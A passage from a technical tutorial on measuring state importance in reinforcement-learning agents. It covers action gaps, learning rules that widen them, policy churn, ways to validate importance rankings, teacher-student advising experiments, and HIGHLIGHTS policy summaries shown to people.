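Here δ is the largest error anywhere, which may be much larger than the typical error. Farahmand also gives a bound based on average error, but it shrinks more slowly as the error falls. With ζ = 1, halving the root-mean-square error divides this second bound by about 2.5, while halving δ divides the first by 4.

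Farahmand's assumption concerns the exact gaps, but a map from a trained network shows estimated ones. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) shows that if small exact gaps are rare and the estimates are close enough to the exact values, small estimated gaps are rare too. Exact ties are an exception, because errors turn them into small positive gaps. Nine cells in our open grid have an action gap of exactly zero, and a trained network would probably give all nine a small positive score.

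A small gap can still make an agent lose a lot of reward while it is learning. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) studies the total reward an agent loses over training compared with optimal play. It shows that, in the hardest tasks of the kind it considers, any learning algorithm's expected loss grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the smallest positive gap. Roughly, an agent needs a number of tries proportional to 1/g² to distinguish two actions whose values differ by g. Each wrong try loses g, so the total loss is proportional to 1/g.

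### Learning rules that widen the gaps

Bellemare and colleagues' rule for moves that leave the agent in place is one of several that widen the action gap. Each subtracts part of an action's shortfall, V(s) − Q(s,a), from the target in the Q-learning rule, r + γV(s′):

- The *consistent Bellman operator* subtracts γP(s|s,a) × [V(s) − Q(s,a)], where P(s|s,a) is the probability that the action leaves the agent in the same state.
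- *Advantage learning*, which they adapt from earlier work by Baird, subtracts α × [V(s) − Q(s,a)], where α is a constant of at least 0 and less than 1 (not the learning rate).

The best action has no shortfall, so its value stays the same. For any other action, let D₀ be the shortfall under the ordinary rule and D the final shortfall under advantage learning. With exact values, D = D₀ + αD, so D = D₀/(1 − α). Setting α to 0.5 therefore doubles every shortfall.

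The table gives advising importance in three cells of our open grid, with γ = 0.9. The best moves are the same under all three rules.

| Cell | Ordinary rule | Consistent Bellman operator | Advantage learning, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 (beside the goal) | 0.190 | 1.000 | 0.380 |
| Row 2, column 2 (away from the walls) | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.342 |
| Row 4, column 4 (far corner) | 0.059 | 0.590 | 0.118 |

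Advantage learning doubles every score, so their order doesn't change. The consistent operator raises the score of every cell beside an outer wall, because it values bumping into the wall as if the agent would keep doing so forever. The far corner has the lowest score under the ordinary rule, but under this operator it scores higher than all four cells away from the walls.

Under these rules, an action value may no longer predict an achievable return. In the cell beside the pit, advantage learning with α = 0.5 assigns a value of −2.9 to falling in, although the worst possible return in that task is −1.

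Bellemare and colleagues prove that a family of such rules preserves the best policy, provided the agent can represent the values exactly. The rules need not determine the values of actions other than the best one. One rule they describe updates an action value only when the update would affect the greedy choice, so the final values of poor actions can depend on their initial values.

They also compared trained networks on the states from one episode of Space Invaders. The networks trained with advantage learning and a variant of it had much larger action gaps and lower state values than the ordinary DQN. Using the same states for every network makes the comparison fair, but the comparison covers only one episode.

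The later papers *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) and *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) use the same two criteria for a learning rule, that it should preserve an optimal action and increase the action gaps. Neither criterion requires the accurate values for poor actions that advising importance needs.

Maps from agents trained with different rules therefore can't be compared directly. Comparing ranks instead of scores removes the effect of advantage learning in the exact case, but not the effect of the consistent operator.

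### Gaps that vary from state to state

Even under the ordinary rule, a network may be accurate enough in one part of a map and not in another. In a corridor with γ = 0.5 where the agent can only move forward or back, the action gap is 0.75 beside the goal and about 0.0007 eleven moves away. An error of 0.001 can therefore reverse the agent's choice at the distant position but not beside the goal.

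Van Seijen and colleagues blamed this unevenness for the failures on their chain. They also ran a control in which each state had its own entry instead of sharing features with its neighbours, and learning worked at every discount factor. When features were shared more widely, learning failed at higher discount factors too. The shared features could still represent the correct values exactly, so the difficulty lay in learning them. A likely reason is that adjusting the values near the goal disturbs those of neighbouring states, where the gaps are smaller.

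Anyone drawing a map from an agent trained with the logarithmic method should convert the values back from the log scale before subtracting them. Otherwise, the scores will mostly reflect ratios between values rather than differences.

### Best actions that keep changing

A map also depends on which training checkpoint it comes from. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared the greedy actions of Atari agents before and after a single learning update. In a typical DQN run, the greedy action changed in about 10% of states. When they informally asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000.

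Most of these changes are probably not improvements. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's score was no longer changing, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. Switches between actions with identical effects did not explain most of the changes. Keeping the training data fixed did not stop them, but replacing the deep network with a linear model greatly reduced them. Schaul and colleagues suggest that they come from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect all states and actions.

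Their results also link churn to the action gap, since advantage learning widened the gaps and substantially reduced churn. When the top two actions swap places, the gap between them passes through zero, so a low score may depend on which update came last. Advising importance should be less sensitive to this swap because the best value changes little.

More recent work examines how churn affects training. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how changes in the values and changes in the policy cause further changes in each other, including in states outside the latest training batch. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) uses the rate at which the policy's actions change to set the batch size. Measuring this rate only requires running the network on a set of states, so using it to check an importance map also takes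 little compute.

To reduce the effect of churn, we can save the network at several points late in training and average the action values before calculating importance. Averaging the importance scores instead is less effective. For example, if two saved networks give a pair of actions the values (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01), the average of the two gaps is 0.01, but the gap between the average values is zero.

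### Four checks on the values

It is best to start with a task small enough to solve exactly. Schaul and colleagues used Catch, a toy game that has few enough states for exact methods but whose optimal values need a nonlinear model such as a neural network. We can train the same kind of network on such a game and compare its importance scores with the exact ones. It helps to report errors in the differences between action values separately from any error shared by all actions in a state. A network that fails this check is unlikely to give reliable scores in a larger task, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will.

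The next check is to retrain the agent with several random seeds, which change the initial weights and the random moves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Henderson and others in which runs that differed only in their seed produced learning curves that did not overlap. That experiment measured performance, not importance. The agents' returns are therefore worth comparing before their maps, since the maps may rightly differ if the agents play differently.

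To compare two maps, we can rank the same n states on each and compute Spearman's rank correlation. If no scores tie, it is

1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a state's two ranks. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and unrelated orders give about 0.

A correlation alone can be misleading. In our pit grid, suppose two agents both rank the four cells beside the pit highest, in the same order, and rank the other ten at random. The correlation still averages about 0.64. On a map with 100 cells, suppose one agent has never learned about the pit and ranks those four cells at the bottom instead of the top. If the agents agree on the order of the other 96, the correlation is still 0.77. We should also report how many of the top-ranked states the maps share.

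Agreement between seeds doesn't show that the values are correct, because every agent may have avoided the same action. *Rollouts* provide a more direct test. We put a simulator in the chosen state, force one action, let the agent play on as usual, and add up the discounted rewards. We repeat this several times for each action, then take the difference between the actions' average returns to get the importance score.

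The number of rollouts needed depends on how much the returns vary. If their standard deviation in our corridor cell is 0.1, about 250 rollouts per action would bring the standard error of a difference down to 0.009, half the advising importance of 0.018. The action gap is half as large as the advising importance, so bringing the standard error down to half the gap would take about 1,000 rollouts per action. If the task and the agent are both deterministic, one rollout per action is enough. Stopping rollouts early can distort the result, since at γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that arrives 400 steps later is still worth 0.018, as much as the advising importance here.

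Rollouts require a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Farahmand and colleagues point out that rollouts also use a lot of data, because each estimate covers only the states tested. Simulating just one step, as we could for agents without action values, takes less computation. Luss and colleagues applied this method to Pac-Man. It gives exactly −1 for moving into our pit, even if the agent has never fallen in. Elsewhere, it still relies on the network's value for the next state, which the agent may rarely enter.

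It's best to test some low-ranked states as well as the highest-ranked ones. If we run rollouts only from the top states, we can find states that the map overrates but not ones that it underrates. We should also expect the highest scores to fall somewhat when tested, since a state may rank near the top partly because of random errors.

The last check is to count how often the agent has visited each state and tried each action there. An agent that moves at random 1% of the time may have visited a cell 1,000 times but tried each of its three inferior actions only two or three times. In tasks with image inputs, the exact state may never recur, so we would have to count visits to groups of similar states.

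### The agent's estimates and the truth about the task

How much these checks matter depends on whether the map is meant to show the agent's own estimates or the real consequences of its choices.

An inaccurate map can still serve the first purpose. Huang and colleagues present critical states as the robot's own view of the task, which a person can compare with their own. For example, a self-driving car may not treat stopping at a red light as critical, and replacing its estimates with correct values would hide that it had failed to learn something important. For such a map, we need to know which saved network produced it and how much the scores change between updates. Retraining with another seed produces a different agent, so we can use it to assess the training method rather than the original agent.

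Some of the network's value estimates don't affect what the agent does. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest value, so the exact value of its worst action doesn't matter as long as it stays below the best. The Q-learning rule doesn't use that value to update other states either, because it takes only the largest value in the next state. A low advising importance beside a pit may therefore mean that the agent would walk in, or only that it has an inaccurate value for a move it never makes. The agent's ranking of its actions shows which is true, because a greedy agent walks in only if it ranks that move highest.

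For the second purpose, we need exact values or rollouts. Rollouts continue with the agent's own policy, so if the agent is bad at recovering from mistakes, a rollout score can be much higher than the score for an optimal agent. In the corridor, stepping back costs an optimal agent two moves and gives an advising importance of 0.018. If an agent gets lost and wastes 20 moves, the score is 0.914 × (1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 0.17.

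Drawing the network's scores and the rollout scores side by side serves both purposes. If the network's score is low beside a pit and the rollout score is high, the agent has probably not learned how much a fall would reduce its return.

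## Testing whether the top-ranked states matter

An accurate map can still rank the wrong states highest, because the formula may favour states that have little effect on the agent's return. We can test for this by changing what happens in the top-ranked states and measuring the result. Researchers have given a learner advice only in those states, let an agent use its own action only in those states, and forced an agent to take a different action there. A ranking fails such a test if its top states have no more effect than states chosen at random.

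### Spending a limited budget of advice

Torrey and Taylor tested advising importance by measuring how fast a student agent learned from a teacher with a budget of n pieces of advice. They compared four rules for spending this budget:

- *Early advising* gives advice in the first n states that the student meets.
- *Importance advising* gives advice only where the teacher's advising importance reaches a threshold t.
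- *Mistake correcting* makes the student announce its next action, and the teacher advises only if the state reaches the threshold and the action is wrong.
- *Predictive advising* works the same way, but the teacher guesses the student's next action from its past moves.

At a threshold of zero, importance advising is the same as early advising, so comparing the two shows what the ranking adds.

In Pac-Man, the budget was 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the steps in one well-played episode. According to Taylor and colleagues, students need between 400 and 800 episodes to learn the game alone. In Mountain Car, the budget was 100. Students regularly paused learning so they could play at least 30 episodes without advice. Torrey and Taylor averaged each resulting learning curve over at least 30 students and compared the areas under the curves.

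The experiments also varied how much the two agents had in common. Some Pac-Man agents used 16 simple features and eventually averaged about 2,600 points, while others used 7 carefully designed features and averaged about 3,800. The Mountain Car agents divided positions and speeds into either coarse or fine tiles. Some agents learned by Q-learning and others by SARSA.

| Task | Teacher and student | Best threshold | Importance advising significantly better than early advising? |
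|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Both SARSA, 16 features | 50 | Yes |
| Pac-Man | Both SARSA, 7 features | 200 | Yes |
| Pac-Man | Q-learning teacher, SARSA student, 16 features | 20 | No |
| Pac-Man | SARSA teacher, Q-learning student, 16 features | 100 | Yes |
| Pac-Man | 7-feature teacher, 16-feature student, both SARSA | 100 | Yes |
| Pac-Man | 16-feature teacher, 7-feature student, both SARSA | 250 | No |
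| Mountain Car | Both SARSA, fine tiles | 175 | Yes |
| Mountain Car | Both Q-learning, coarse tiles | 180 | Yes |
| Mountain Car | Coarse-tile teacher, fine-tile student, both SARSA | 120 | Yes |
| Mountain Car | Fine-tile teacher, coarse-tile student, both SARSA | 175 | Yes |

The ranking helped in eight of the ten pairings, but Torrey and Taylor describe its advantage in Pac-Man as slight. When a 16-feature teacher advised a 7-feature student, importance advising was no better than no advice. Mistake correcting beat importance advising in all six Pac-Man pairings.

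*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) reports similar comparisons in Pac-Man, with scores averaged over 1,000 training episodes and 30 trials using a 7-feature teacher.

| Rule | 16-feature student | 7-feature student |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,485 | 3,080 |
| Early advising | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| Importance advising | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| Mistake correcting | 2,086 | 3,430 |

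For the 16-feature student, early advising added 425 points and choosing important states added another 116. The 7-feature student gained 350 points from mistake correcting but only 82 from importance advising, which was not a significant improvement over no advice. Importance advising presumably wasted much of its advice on moves that this student already got right.

### What else could explain the gains

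Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best one, whereas early advising has nothing to tune. If none of the thresholds helped and their results differed only by chance, the best of ten would still beat early advising by about 1.1 standard errors of the difference on average, and significance in a t-test requires about 2. This advantage is unlikely to account for eight significant results, but it makes the small ones less convincing. Choosing the threshold on one group of students and testing it on another would remove the problem.

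The threshold also changes when the student receives advice. In Fachantidis and colleagues' experiments, early advising used up the budget in 2 episodes, while importance advising took 10 episodes with the 16-feature student and 30 with the other student. Part of the gain may therefore come from spreading the advice over more episodes, regardless of which states receive it.

Taylor and colleagues included a rule that can help to separate these explanations because it gives advice once every few steps, regardless of importance. In their StarCraft task, with a budget of 50, this rule, early advising and importance advising all helped a student with a good teacher, with no significant difference between them. Mistake correcting beat all three. The experiment doesn't show a benefit from the ranking, though with only 15 trials per rule it could have missed a modest one.

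In Pac-Man, Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference between advising importance with a threshold of 100 and versions that measured the spread of values with variance or absolute deviation instead. When they raised the threshold for advising importance to 250, the teacher gave so little advice that the student learned almost as slowly as it would have alone. None of these experiments tested the action gap.

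### Good players can be poor teachers

An advised student usually goes back to its own policy right after the advised move, but the teacher's action values estimate the return if the teacher keeps playing well. Fachantidis and colleagues suspected that this mismatch could make advice misleading. A far-sighted teacher might recommend the first move of a long plan that a short-sighted student never completes.

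Five Pac-Man teachers learned with different discount factors, and a sixth learned with R-learning, which compares rewards with their long-run average instead of discounting them. Each teacher gave advice on every fourth step, up to 1,000 times, to students with five different discount factors.

The best player had γ = 0.9 and averaged 3,634 points. The R-learning agent was the worst player, averaging 2,493, and the agent with γ = 0.999 averaged 2,608, yet these two helped students the most as teachers. Students with γ = 0.2 did significantly worse with advice from a teacher with the same discount factor than with no advice. Matching the teacher's and student's discount factors therefore didn't guarantee good advice, and Fachantidis and colleagues found no clear pattern between the discount factors and the results.

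The two most helpful teachers had the most consistent scores. The standard deviation of their scores was 28% of their average, compared with 33% for the best player and 44% to 48% for the rest. In a follow-up with 30 similarly trained teachers, this ratio had a correlation of −0.3 with the students' scores. The teachers' own average scores had a correlation of 0.3, which narrowly missed significance, so there is little evidence that consistency is a better predictor of teaching ability than average score.

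Because these teachers gave advice at fixed intervals, the experiment tested the actions they recommended, not a ranking of states. Its results still affect how we interpret an advice test, since a student may fail to improve either because the ranking chose the wrong states or because the teacher recommended actions that work only for the teacher.

### Keeping the agent's own action in some states

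We can test this more directly, without a student. We let the agent use its own action in the top-ranked states, replace its action with a simple default in all other states, and measure how much of its usual return remains.

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) applies this test to a ranking that needs no action values. It adapts a method for finding bugs, in which programmers run many tests on a program and suspect a line of code if it runs more often in failed tests than in successful ones. In the paper's version, an agent plays many episodes and takes a default action in a random selection of the states it meets. The main default is to repeat the previous action. An episode passes if its reward exceeds a chosen level, and a state ranks high if episodes tend to fail when the agent takes the default there.

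They combined four formulas for this. One of them, Tarantula, simplifies to f/(f + p) if we treat the default action as the suspected fault. Here f is the share of failed episodes visiting the state in which the agent took the default action there, and p is the same share for passed episodes. If f is 0.9 and p is 0.2, the score is about 0.82. If the default action makes no difference, the two shares are about equal and the score is about 0.5.

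Since the agent takes the default in many states during the same episode, it may not recover at once from a bad move. This resembles the fallible continuation policy that made the doorway stand out in our 3 by 3 room. The scores also depend on the default. On a map of MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent can turn or move forward, states where the agent had to turn scored higher than states where it walked straight, because repeating the last move is already correct on a straight path.

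Pouget and colleagues then restored the agent's own actions, starting with the highest-ranked states, until it regained 90% of its original performance. The table compares their ranking with a random order in six of their tasks.

| Task | States restored, statistical ranking | States restored, random order | Steps with own action, statistical ranking | Steps with own action, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
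| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |

The ranking looks better when measured by the share of states than by the share of steps. In Space Invaders, the agent used its own action in 30% of the states, but it met those states so often that they covered 93% of its steps. In Phoenix, the random order needed fewer of the agent's own actions than the ranking did. In six of the 23 Atari games, the ranking never recovered 90% of the performance. In 13 of the other 17, the agent still chose its own action on at least 84% of its steps.

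A second baseline ranked states by how often the agent visited them. It did well when measured by the share of states but much worse when measured by the share of steps, because it restores the agent's own action in the states where the agent spends most of its time. A test that counts only states could therefore favor a ranking that uses no information about consequences.

Pouget and colleagues report whichever of the four formulas did best at each point, which somewhat favours their method. Some of the failures, though, come from the size of the games. The agent takes the default in any state that never came up while they were computing the ranking, so even restoring every ranked state may not be enough. They group similar Atari images to reduce this problem. In Breakout, describing the state by the positions of the ball and paddle raised the share of states needed from 10% to 40% but lowered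 the share of steps from 54% to 41%.

They also compared a good CartPole agent with a poor one. When states were ranked for the good agent, the two agents chose the same action 80% of the time in the top tenth, and most of their differences were in lower-ranked states. This fits the advice experiments, where advice in important states often matched the action the student would have taken anyway. A ranking can identify the states that matter most and still be a poor guide to where a weak agent needs to improve.

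Later work extended the approach. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) ranks decisions by a causal method, which performed about as well as the statistical ranking in a MiniGrid world with lava. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) ranks groups of states and argues that this describes importance more accurately than ranking single states. One reason to rank groups is that an agent may get two chances to take the same exit. Missing only one does little harm, so each state ranks low on its own, but missing both could ruin the run.

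Pouget and colleagues did not test advising importance or the action gap. Their results show that a ranking can beat random and frequency baselines in some tasks, but not that a ranking by value differences would do so.

### Agents that learn to hand over control

Jacq and colleagues plotted a similar curve for their lazy-MDP agents, which incur a penalty whenever they override a default policy. They trained agents on six Atari games with penalties from 0.005 to 0.2 and a uniformly random default, and compared the scores with those of an ordinary DQN.

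| Game | Share of steps under the agent's control | Score relative to DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | Less than 10% | Almost 100% |
| Private Eye | 20% | More than 100% |
| Zaxxon | Less than 30% | 80% |

In Frostbite, an agent with a low fee scored twice as much as the DQN. These results suggest that some games need few deliberate decisions, although each figure averages only three training runs. The percentages also set 0% at zero reward rather than at the random default's score. An agent that always acted randomly could therefore score above 0%, so the percentages don't show how much the controlled steps added.

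The lazy-MDP agents were trained with the default policy, so they can prepare for the random moves that follow when they hand over control. An ordinary DQN was not trained this way, so its score in Gravitar might collapse if we replaced 90% of its actions with random ones, even if we kept the most important 10%. The lazy-MDP results therefore do not validate an importance map computed afterwards from another agent's action values. To validate such a map, we have to rank the original agent's states and replace its actions without further training.

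### Forcing a different action

We can also test a ranking with rollouts like those for checking action values, by forcing another action in one state at a time. Clifford and colleagues score whole runs by multiplying advising importance by another term, and they used forced actions to support this score.

The experiments used agents trained on Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing up to a target height, and LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land. The runs came from throughout training, so they included both good and bad play, and were ranked with each version of the score. The table gives averages for the top five runs.

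| Score | Acrobot reward | LunarLander reward | LunarLander steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising importance alone | −69.0 | 116.9 | 1,000 |
| × relative value | −69.0 | 188.1 | 433 |
| × confidence | −72.2 | 121.3 | 871 |
| × Bellman error | −69.8 | 117.4 | 1,000 |
| × goal proximity, rescaled to a known range | −69.0 | 120.6 | 1,000 |
| × goal proximity, relative to the final state | −67.8 | 207.1 | 319 |

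Goal proximity relative to the final state did best in both tasks, but only narrowly in Acrobot. In LunarLander, advising importance alone selected runs that reached the time limit without landing. The other version of goal proximity did almost as badly, so the result depends heavily on how goal proximity is scaled.

The comparison includes neither a random selection of runs nor a ranking by total reward. Leaving out the ranking is important because it would find the runs with the highest reward by definition. The table shows which scores favour successful runs, but we can find those runs without a measure of importance.

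Clifford and colleagues then took the best run under each of two scores. At each step of these runs, they replaced the original action with another and let the agent finish from there. For the run selected with goal proximity, every alternative run was longer in Acrobot and earned less in LunarLander. For the run selected by advising importance alone, some alternatives were better than the original.

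This shows that one run was harder to improve than the other, as we would expect if it was simply a better run. It doesn't test whether high-scoring states matter more than low-scoring ones, because Clifford and colleagues forced changes at every step and compared two different runs. To test that, we would force changes at high-ranked and low-ranked states of the *same* run and compare the losses. Clifford and colleagues propose something close to this as future work. They suggest finding the few critical states in a single optimal run and generating alternatives only from those.

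A forced-action test can also be circular. If the action values are correct, the average loss from forcing an action equals the difference between two of them, so the test only checks whether the values are accurate. To test whether the ranking predicts an agent's performance over a whole run, we have to know how often the agent reaches each state.

### How visits enter the total loss

A result called the *performance-difference lemma* shows how importance and visits combine. Suppose an agent acts uniformly at random, visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Let V*(s) be the value of a state under optimal play. At each step, the agent loses the difference between V*(s) and what it gets by making its move and then playing optimally. We discount these losses and add them up:

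[V*(s₀) − r₀ − γV*(s₁)] + γ[V*(s₁) − r₁ − γV*(s₂)] + …

The later values cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping, leaving V*(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). The average of this difference is the return the agent loses by acting randomly instead of optimally.

Because the agent picks every action equally often, its average loss on a visit to s is the best-minus-mean gap under optimal continuation. Therefore

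return lost = Σ N(s) × gap(s) = [1/(1 − γ)] × Σ d(s) × gap(s),

where N(s) is the expected number of visits by the random agent, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. Multiplying N(s) by 1 − γ gives the visit frequency d(s), which adds up to 1 over all states if we count the end of a run as a state that the agent never leaves.

A bright cell that the random agent never reaches therefore adds nothing to the loss. A gap of 25 that comes up once in 10,000 runs adds an average of 0.0025 per run, while a gap of 0.1 that comes up five times per run adds 0.5. An importance map shows gap(s) but not N(s), so we can't tell from it which states account for most of the loss.

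The same argument works for any policy if we replace the gap with the average loss from that policy's own choices. Fachantidis and colleagues define a similar sum for a student, called value regret, which adds up the optimal value of the best action minus that of the student's chosen action at each step. Importance advising uses the worst action's value instead of the chosen action's because the teacher doesn't know what the student will do. Mistake correcting at least avoids the states where the student's choice would lose nothing, which helps explain its advantage.

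### Visits in the room with one exit

We can check the lemma in our room of 3 by 3 cells, where each move gives a reward of −1, γ is 1 and we count only the moves needed to leave. From a far corner, an optimal agent needs 4 moves and a random agent needs 54.5 on average, so acting randomly lowers the expected return by 50.5.

The cell beside the doorway has a best-minus-mean gap of 1.5 under optimal continuation. The random agent leaves on one in four visits to this cell, so it visits the cell four times on average. The cell therefore contributes 4 × 1.5 = 6 to the total, or about 12%.

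Despite that result, this cell matters. If the agent acts optimally there and randomly everywhere else, it leaves the first time it reaches the cell, and the average falls from 54.5 moves to 19.5. A single correct decision recovers 35 of the 50.5 lost moves, or about 69%.

The two percentages differ because changing the agent's action also changes where it goes afterwards. We can account for this by splitting the same loss a second way, using the *optimal* agent's visits and gaps computed with *random* continuation. Along the wall from the far corner, those gaps are 2.5, 4.5, 8.5 and 35. They again add up to 50.5, but the cell beside the doorway now accounts for 35 of that total.

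In the reverse case, an otherwise optimal agent that acts randomly only beside the doorway needs 6 extra moves. Choosing well there therefore saves 35 moves for an agent that is random elsewhere and 6 for one that is optimal elsewhere. A keep-only test measures something like the first number, and a test that removes single decisions from a good agent measures the second. A ranking can do well on one test and badly on the other, so both are worth running.

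### A test protocol

The following procedure tests a ranking from any trained agent in a task that we can simulate.

1. Fix the agent, the starting states and the default policy before looking at any results. Use a uniformly random default, and repeat the test with a natural one such as repeating the last action. Pouget and colleagues found mostly small differences between these two defaults, but that may not hold in other tasks.
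2. Rank the states by advising importance, the action gap and the best-minus-mean gap. Add a ranking by the best-minus-mean gap multiplied by the number of visits. Count the visits in separate runs, some of them with random actions mixed in, because an agent that often takes the default will enter states that the original agent avoids.
3. Add two baselines: visit frequency alone, and at least 20 random orders of the same states.
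4. For each ranking, keep the agent's own action in the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of states and use the default elsewhere. Plot the return against the share of states and, separately, against the share of steps on which the agent used its own action. Set 0% at the return of the default policy alone and 100% at the return of the full agent.
5. Reverse the test by using the default in the top-ranked states and the agent's own action everywhere else. A good ranking should now make the return fall faster than the baselines do.
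6. Pick equal numbers of visited states from the top, middle and bottom of each ranking. In each state, force an action that the agent would not have chosen, continue with the agent's policy and record the loss. Draw the forced action at random, since always forcing the worst one would favour advising importance.
7. Choose any threshold on one set of runs and report results from another. Repeat everything with several independently trained agents, and give the spread between them.

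A ranking passes step 4 only if it beats both the random orders and the visit-frequency ranking at the same share of steps. If it beats only the random orders, the number of visits may explain its success. If the ranking that includes visits does much better than the ranking by action gap alone, the map should show visit counts beside its colours.

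## Showing the top-ranked states to people

An importance map can show every state of a small grid world, but a Pac-Man agent passes through about 2,000 states in one well-played game. That is too many for a person to study, so in larger tasks the ranking determines which few they see. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) describe an algorithm that chooses k clips, each l states long, from recordings of an agent to give a viewer a good idea of what the agent can do. They compare such a policy summary to the videos that sports scouts make of a player, except that a summary should also include the agent's failures.

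### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS builds the summary while the agent plays:

1. Let the agent play, and keep its latest l states in memory.
2. In each new state, compute advising importance from the agent's own action values.
3. If the summary has fewer than k clips, add one for this state. If it is full, add one only if this state scores higher than the lowest-scoring state in the summary, and discard that state's clip.
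4. Record a few more states, so that the clip also shows what happened next.
5. Wait for a fixed number of states before considering another, so that clips don't overlap. Continue until the last simulation ends.

In the Pac-Man experiments, each summary had five clips of 40 states each, chosen from 50 simulated games. Each clip showed 29 states before the important one and 10 after it, and the algorithm skipped 50 states before checking for another important state. If all 50 games were well played, the viewer would see about 0.2% of the agent's moves.

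Because of the waiting period, the algorithm can store a clip with a score lower than its peak. Suppose the lowest score in a full summary is 50, and the scores rise through 60, 80 and 100 as a ghost closes in. The algorithm adds a clip at 60 and ignores the two higher scores. The viewer still sees the peak if it comes within ten states, but the clip is stored with a score of 60, so a less important moment with a score of 70 could later replace it.

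### Two clips of the same moment

Plain HIGHLIGHTS looks at each state separately, so it can fill a summary with near-duplicates. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant in the same paper, compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the lowest-scoring one. If the new state scores higher, it replaces the similar one.

Suppose k = 2 and only four states are candidates. We describe each state by Pac-Man's column, Pac-Man's row and the distance to the nearest ghost, and measure similarity by the straight-line distance between these triples.

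| Step | Situation | State | Score | HIGHLIGHTS keeps steps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ghost one cell away, lower-left corridor | (3, 4, 1) | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | Power pellet within reach, upper right | (15, 12, 9) | 40 | 20, 80 | 20, 80 |
| 140 | Ghost one cell away, lower-left corridor | (4, 4, 1) | 95 | 20, 140 | 80, 140 |
| 200 | Open corridor, no ghost nearby | (12, 10, 8) | 5 | 20, 140 | 80, 140 |

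At step 140, plain HIGHLIGHTS compares that step's score, 95, with the lowest score, 40, and discards the power pellet. The viewer then sees two escapes from a ghost in the same corridor and never learns what the agent does about pellets. Step 140 is only 1 unit from step 20 but about 15.8 from step 80, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares 95 with step 20's score, 90, and replaces the earlier escape.

The outcome can depend on the order of events. If both escapes came first and filled the two empty places, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would reject the pellet, because its score of 40 would be too low to replace the escape it was compared with. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, avoid this by recording 10,000 steps first. They then sort the recorded states and add them from the highest-ranked down, skipping any that are too similar to those already in the summary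 or to the frames around them. In our trace, this selects steps 140 and 80 whatever the order of events.

They measured the distances between pairs of states in a random sample of 1,000 and set the similarity threshold so that only 3% of those distances fell below it. The states are screen images, which they compared pixel by pixel. This removed obvious duplicates, but two images can differ mainly in how many pellets are left, which is a poor guide to whether the agent is showing the same skill.

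### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Every participant saw every kind of summary. They watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the game score hidden, and chose the agent they would want to play for them. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

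The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with two alternatives. One, called First, showed the first five clips of the agent's play, and the other, called Random, drew five clips at random. All the summaries had the same number and length of clips.

Participants were more likely to choose the better agent with HIGHLIGHTS, with odds of a correct choice 12.09 times as high as with First and 2.38 times as high as with Random. So someone who was right 60% of the time with Random would be right about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over Random was significant for only one of the three pairs, the agents with 400 and 2,000 episodes of training. The First summaries, made from the first clips, were misleading for the easiest pair, probably because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

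The second experiment, with 48 new participants, replaced First with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Compared with Random, the odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The diversity rule made a significant difference only when participants compared the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. For that pair, the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often mentioned that they had seen the weakest agent get eaten or the second-weakest eat ghosts.

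In the second experiment, participants made better choices with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it has left out.

### Deciding when to take control

Summaries have uses other than choosing between agents. Huang and colleagues asked whether people who had seen an agent's critical states would know when to take control from it.

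In their first study, the researchers used Pong and divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had built by hand. One set was correct, one left out a critical state, two included states that weren't critical, and one showed the agent making a wrong move. The sixth group read only that the agent won 95% of its games.

The wrong move sharply lowered people's trust (p < 0.0001). Leaving out a critical state or adding a false one did not significantly change the ratings. Almost half the people who saw the correct set said they would take control in a critical state, even though they had seen the agent handle similar ones well.

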